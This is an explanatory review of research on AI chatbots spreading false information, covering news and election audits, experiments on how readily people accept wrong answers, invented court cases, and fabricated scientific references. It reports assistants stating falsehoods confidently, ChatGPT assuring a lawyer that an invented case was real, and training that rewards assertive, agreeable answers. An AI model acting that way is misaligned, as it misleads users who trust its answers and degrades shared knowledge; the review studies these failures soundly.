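The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published the largest international audit of AI assistants' answers about news in October 2025. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in 14 languages. Journalists assessed about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems affected 31% of answers and major accuracy problems affected 20%, so most of the answers with a significant problem had no major factual error. Some factual errors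 were basic, such as naming Francis as pope weeks after his death. The broadcasters had asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own journalism where possible, which few ordinary users do.

NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings of news sources, runs a narrower test. Its staff choose ten false claims that are spreading online and ask each chatbot about every claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated the false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Individual chatbots' rates ranged from 10% to 57%.

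The headline is accurate but leaves out how often the chatbots declined to answer. The Decoder reports that they did so 31% of the time in August 2024 and never a year later, after they had gained web search.

| NewsGuard audit | Repeated the claim | Declined to answer | Refuted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The refutation figures follow from the other two columns. Chatbots spread more falsehoods and corrected more of them because they had stopped declining to answer. Whether this is a deterioration or an improvement depends on whether a refusal is considered harmless or a failure.

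In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated more than 28% of the false claims they were tested on, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports an August audit that covered only pro-China falsehoods. Ten Western chatbots failed to debunk them 24% of the time, and seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer, so it does not measure the difference in how often the two groups stated falsehoods.

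### Two tests from August 2026

NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard tested both chatbots and search engines. They took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, one question of the second kind asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, along with the AI summaries that the first three displayed.

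*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots debunked propaganda narratives about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed the premise or its sources accurately and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". Chatbots failed completely in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while search engines failed on 18 of 120 result pages (15%).

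The scoring was generous to both search engines and chatbots. A page of search results passed if even one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood uncritically, although a user might well click on another. A chatbot was not penalized in this comparison for a muddled answer. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. The chatbots' lead is encouraging, but it is based on only 15 narratives and could shrink with a different selection.

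AI summaries debunked the narratives most of the time, but less often than ordinary search links did. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually debunked the narrative. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and usually failed to debunk it, and DuckDuckGo's results fell in between. Google replied that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

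Two days before NPR's report, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published a much less favourable analysis. Its staff asked chatbots neutral questions about false claims and fake content circulating online, before and after publishing their own fact checks, and found 39 major errors. Grok described an AI-generated video of Keir Starmer answering his critics as real. ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as genuine. Some errors involved mistaking real content for fake. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro classed real footage of a 2020 market fire as AI-generated.

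Publishing a correction did not always help. Both versions of Gemini still treated the Artemis image as real afterwards, and Grok did the same with a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Google and OpenAI objected to the analysis. Full Fact had accessed the models through developer interfaces, which can behave differently from the consumer apps.

The two results are compatible because the questions differed. NPR asked about stories, some months old, that written reports could refute. Many of Full Fact's questions required a model to say what an image or video showed, sometimes before any fact check existed. Other evidence suggests that chatbots are particularly weak at this. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a New York law and policy institute, said that chatbots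 were uniformly bad at recognising AI-generated images, including some they had created themselves.

### Elections

In January 2024, election officials and other experts tested five models' answers to election questions for AIDP's *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) and found that all five performed poorly. That summer, within hours of Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, Grok produced false headlines that Kamala Harris had missed the ballot deadline in several states, according to the German broadcaster DW.

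Several groups repeated the exercise before the midterms of November 2026. The fullest account is *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), from the think tank the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. The researchers put 20 questions about each of ten states to six models, in English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary questions about voting and five contained a false or misleading claim. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers two rounds of testing of ChatGPT and Google's AI answers. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, and Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports Forum AI's results for elections. The Brennan Center's researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories.

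| Test | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| De la Fuente and colleagues, ordinary questions in English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| The same questions in Spanish | Outdated or inaccurate | 18% |
| The same team, leading questions in English | Did not refute the claim | 9% |
| States United, autumn 2025 | Verifiable factual error | 8.2% (ChatGPT), 6.9% (Google) |
| States United, early 2026 | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
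| Forum AI | Factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI | Error, bias or poor choice of source | 90% |
| Brennan Center | Factual error | About 33% |
| Brennan Center | Error or bad citation | About 50% |

States United's count of zero factual errors needs careful interpretation, because during the second round Google began to answer many election questions with only a list of links, which can hardly contain a factual error. At least 79 of the 402 responses took this form. ChatGPT's zero is more meaningful, but ChatGPT left declared candidates out of 89% of its answers about races for governor.

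The errors that de la Fuente and colleagues found could cause someone to lose their vote. Five of the six models gave the deadline for Arizona voters to correct a signature problem as five business days, when the rule for 2026 is five calendar days. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. The models also left out conditions that they could supply when asked. In Utah, voters should write four identifying digits on a postal ballot, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. Ten of 12 answers mentioned this when the question was about the digits, but only four of 36 did when the question was about postal voting more broadly.

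The chatbots handled conspiracy theories better. They disputed every one that the Brennan Center presented, even when pressed repeatedly, though many replies contained mistakes. De la Fuente's team likewise found that only 1% of answers to leading questions in English affirmed the false claim. Both teams tested stories that journalists and fact-checkers have covered for years.

Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that, in NewsGuard's September audit, seven chatbots cited partisan websites that resemble local newspapers in 48.2% of 168 answers, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. An answer that cites one of these sites can still be true, but readers would want to know that the source is partisan.

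### Why the rates differ

The rates differ partly because the questions are worded differently. A third of NewsGuard's regular prompts ask the chatbot to help spread a falsehood, which Weidinger and colleagues would class as malicious use rather than risk III.1. NewsGuard's overall rate therefore overstates how often an honest user would encounter false claims. But leading questions aren't always harder for models than neutral ones. In tests by de la Fuente and colleagues, models refuted well-known myths more reliably than they explained postal voting.

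The timing of an audit matters as much. In June 2025 NewsGuard (2025) recorded a failure rate of 40% (28% false answers and 12% refusals) and linked the high rate of false answers to a surge of breaking news, including the war between Israel and Iran. A month later the rate was 25%, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The chatbots could hardly have improved that much in a month. Each audit uses ten claims, so one claim that every chatbot repeats adds ten percentage points to the rate. Abu-Fadel describes separate research in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of the rest.

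How an audit defines an error can change its result more than either of these factors. Forum AI's figure rises from 36% to 90% when bias and sourcing problems count as errors. In NPR's test, the chatbots' failure rate is about 25% if muddled answers count as failures and 7% if they do not. Only NPR's audit includes ordinary search results, so the others cannot show whether a chatbot's users are worse informed than they would have been without it.

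None of these figures measures how often the products are wrong in ordinary use. Auditors deliberately choose difficult material, which raises the error rates. De la Fuente and colleagues picked states with recent changes in the law, and NewsGuard picks claims that are already misleading people. But most auditors ask only one question in a fresh conversation, whereas real users follow up, push back and bring their own assumptions, which could make the answers worse. Estimating the ordinary error rate would require checking a random sample of real conversations for errors, and the companies hold those records.

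## Whether people believe false answers, and what follows

An audit counts false answers but doesn't show whether anyone believed them. To measure belief, researchers give people questions with a model's answers, some of them deliberately wrong, and count how often people adopt the wrong ones.

### Can people tell when an answer is wrong?

In experiments with reasoning puzzles, people followed most of a chatbot's wrong answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 participants across three experiments puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. Participants could consult a chatbot, which gave correct advice on some puzzles and faulty advice on others. In one experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted it followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8%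 of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. A lack of information doesn't explain the result, because puzzles of this kind contain everything a person needs to check the advice.

People checked more when they had a financial incentive and immediate feedback. In another experiment, with 450 participants, half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether their answer was right. PsyPost reports that this group rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others.

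In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. When Theta gave a bare answer, they agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. The wrong answer often looked more plausible because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the gap does not show a general preference for false answers.

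This also means that many participants would have been wrong without Theta. If more than 50% would have erred unaided and 78% erred after seeing a wrong answer, the wrong answer itself misled fewer than 28 in every 100. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 76 hard items that a model got wrong. People who saw the model's top two answers adopted incorrect ones more often than not, yet they scored no worse than people in the baseline condition.

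In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI.

### Length, sources and warnings

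Longer explanations make people more confident in a model's answer but no better at judging whether it is correct. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct, using only the model's explanation. Some explanations ran to about 100 words, while others stated only the answer and how sure the model was. Participants gave higher estimates when the explanations were long.

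The researchers calculated how often participants rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They scored about 0.6 with the models' ordinary explanations, while the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt that participants did not get from the explanations.

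Wording can convey some of that information. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which phrases such as "I am not sure" matched the model's confidence, participants' ratings became more accurate, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. A warning that the model is unsure is of limited use to people who have no better answer and can't look one up. The participants lacked specialist knowledge, and when they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

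Sources give people a way to check. Kim and colleagues varied what came with Theta's answer:

| Shown with the answer | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources alone cut acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. Some were suspicious when a link was missing. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but an irrelevant link might reassure people just as well. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (70%) than when it was consistent (83%).

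The best format depends on how accurate the model is. Suppose the rates in the table held for a model that is right 90% of the time. Showing an explanation along with the sources would then lead people to accept about six more correct answers and one more false one per 100 questions. At 50% accuracy, the increase in false answers accepted would be slightly larger than the increase in correct ones.

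General disclaimers do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed the experiments and found that these warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. A notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better and improved error detection in three kinds of task. Another approach is to have the model argue for both possible answers. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who read such arguments were more accurate when the model's own guess was wrong, though this came from an exploratory analysis.

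### Reliance and accuracy

Weidinger and colleagues' warning about a model that is right 99% of the time depends on how much more readily people accept its errors than those of a less reliable model. None of these experiments measures that, because they vary whether a particular answer is right but not how reliable the model is overall. Kim and colleagues fixed reliability at 50%. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, and describes the effect of usually correct advice as untested. Older research on automation gives the warning some support. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes work by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid performed worse than people with no aid.

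The experiments limit the argument. Participants accepted 78% of bare wrong answers from a model that was right half the time, and acceptance cannot exceed 100%. A model with half as many errors would therefore leave them with fewer false beliefs per answer, however much they trusted it. The same holds for Shaw and Nave's participants, who accepted about 58% of faulty advice when they had bonuses and feedback. In ordinary use, people who repeatedly catch a model in errors may become much more sceptical than these participants were. If they don't, the argument has to rest on total harm rather than harm per answer.

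### Conversations that leave people better informed

Experiments that use planted errors cannot show whether chatbots misinform people overall. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in Science that short conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average. The 2,190 participants each described a theory they believed and their evidence for it, and the model responded to that evidence. The effect was still present two months later. The researchers had instructed the model to argue against the theory, so its behavior differed from an ordinary assistant's.

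In 2025, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared chatbots with internet search, a test closer to everyday use. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, discussing political issues with a chatbot raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones about as much as searching did. This is probably the best evidence against a simple reading of III.1, because the trials measured the effect of correct answers as well as errors and compared chatbots with what people would otherwise have used.

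The result is less favourable in medicine. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading models to identify a condition and decide what to do about it. Participants did worse than the models did alone, and no better than people using their ordinary resources.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have relied on false answers in court, where their reputations were at stake. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. In 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that appeals courts now quote Castel's line "A fake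 opinion is not 'existing law'" to other lawyers.

Later penalties have been heavier, and some lawyers have repeated the error after a warning. Scientific American reports that in April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised to stop citing invented cases and then cited more in the next sentence. In August a disciplinary tribunal in England struck a foreign lawyer off its register for using AI to produce submissions that cited non-existent cases, and for doing so again after the first errors were discovered. He also had a criminal conviction, but the tribunal said it would have struck him off for the AI errors alone.

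Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the main international database of such decisions. In May 2026 Fortune reported that cases had risen within a year from two or three a month to about five a day. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, puts the total in late November at 2,334. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin does not think these numbers are high, and he attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. The fourth-quarter figure is about two cases a day, half the third-quarter rate, though some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet.

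British figures show the opposite trend. The barrister Matthew Lee's tracker held 76 entries on 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, Lee, 2026) and 100 on 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee, 2026). Lee knew of two or three cases in February 2025, so the tracker grew by about one entry a week until September and by three a week afterwards. Some of the new entries may be older judgments that Lee found late, and the tracker includes suspected and disputed cases. People representing themselves account for 64% of the entries and lawyers for 18%.

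Both counts include only errors that a court noticed and mentioned in a decision. Invented cases are the easiest errors to notice, since anyone can look one up and find nothing. In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Hicks adds that even the strongest models sometimes rely on decisions that a later court set aside, or concede points that the client did not need to give up. A judge has to read the cited case to catch a misstatement, and may never discover a needless concession. The fall in Charlotin's figures is therefore good evidence that fewer invented cases reach the courts, but much weaker evidence that lawyers are relying on fewer false answers.

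### Invented references in science

In November 2022 Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, with a public demonstration that could summarise research and write encyclopaedia articles. Users soon showed that it wrote authoritative-sounding nonsense, including an article on the history of bears in space, and attributed invented papers to real scientists. Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had the same weakness, and kept it online.

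Fabricated references have since become more common in biomedical papers. Maxim Topaz and colleagues, in a letter to The Lancet in May 2026, audited about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, an open archive. They compared each reference that had an identification number with the record for that number, and searched for the title elsewhere if the two did not match. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that they found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

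Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from four collections and measured how far the share they could not find had risen above its level before ChatGPT. Subtracting that earlier level accounts for ordinary errors and obscure but real works, though it cannot identify which references a model invented. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

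The two methods give very different results for the same archive. PubMed Central papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz and colleagues found about 57 per 10,000, even in early 2026. Their method skips references without an identification number, and an invented reference may well lack one. Their figure is therefore best read as a minimum, while the higher estimate holds only if the baseline stayed constant.

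Some conferences have higher rates. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three leading conferences on language technology. The researchers who wrote those papers presumably know better than most that language models invent references. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026).

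Paper mills, which sell fake research, also invent references, so a fabricated reference does not prove that a model produced it or that the author believed it. But Zhao and colleagues found that untraceable titles were more common in the references of papers whose wording suggested AI use. Papers with such titles usually had only a few, among many genuine ones. That pattern fits authors who accept a model's suggestions without checking each one.

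The rise also shows how total harm can grow while models improve. In a 2023 test, GPT-3.5 invented 55% of the references it supplied and GPT-4 invented 18%. But fabricated references in published papers increased most sharply from mid-2024, when better models and search tools were available. Growing use appears to have outweighed the gain in accuracy.

Review catches few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, and that 85.3% of those in a sample of biology preprints survive into the journal version. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers in Topaz's audit. Automatic checkers find most bad references but raise too many false alarms. The most sensitive tool tested in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) caught 32 of 33 problematic references but also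 flagged 36 of 71 sound ones. If it performed the same way on an archive where 0.27% of references were invented, fewer than one in 100 of its flags would be correct.

### Careless speech and shared trust

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, argue that smaller errors are more dangerous than invented cases or papers, which readers can at least look up. They use the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident answers that contain slight inaccuracies, oversimplifications, misleading references or bias. The idea draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which the speaker wants to be convincing and is indifferent to the truth.

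Wachter and colleagues argue that developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, and that raters tend to prefer assertive answers that agree with what they already think. In their account, users treat fluent language as a sign of understanding, so they remember the model's successes and overlook small mistakes. Because nobody corrects these mistakes, they pass into essays, research and public debate, and over time they degrade knowledge and make it more uniform. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the law should oblige developers to reduce careless speech, partly by drawing on a wider range of sources.

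The experiments support the step about users, since people accept most wrong answers and long explanations make them more confident. There is also some evidence of growing uniformity. Zhao and colleagues found that when a hallucinated reference names a real scientist, that person has on average 58% more citations than scientists named in comparable genuine references. Even the genuine references in the affected papers lean towards prominent authors, and checking each reference for accuracy would not reveal this skew.

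It is harder to show that small errors accumulate. Wachter and colleagues themselves say that this harm is hard to measure, which makes the claim difficult to confirm or refute. Small errors build up only if they are wrong in the same direction or if later work relies on them. Both are possible, because many people use the same few models and developers train new models on web text. One British tribunal judge left the names of suspected fake cases out of a published decision for fear that a model would learn them from it. Topaz says that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references, and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform medical care. But textbooks and newspapers also simplify and make mistakes, so the net effect depends on which sources the models replace.

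Careless speech that goes unnoticed would not reduce trust. Surveys suggest trust in AI answers is fairly high. In a BBC survey published in October 2025, just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they trusted AI to summarise news accurately. In a six-country survey by the Reuters Institute that year, about half of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they trusted them. Respondents to the BBC survey blamed news organisations as well as AI developers for errors in AI news summaries, so a publisher could lose credibility over a mistake it did not make.

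These are stated attitudes, which can differ from behaviour. About a third of those who had seen AI search answers told the Reuters Institute that they regularly clicked through to the sources. Kim and colleagues recorded what people did, and participants opened a source on 26% of the occasions when they had one. Neither survey gave some people false answers and then compared their trust in the news with a control group's. Such an experiment could test the last link in III.1 directly, at least over a short period.

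Institutions have begun to check what they used to take on trust. The organisers of ACL 2026, a major conference on language technology, examined the final versions of accepted papers and found citations to non-existent work in more than 100 of them. In October 2026, the Civil Justice Council recommended that witnesses in civil cases in England and Wales declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026), a step that would add work for honest witnesses too.
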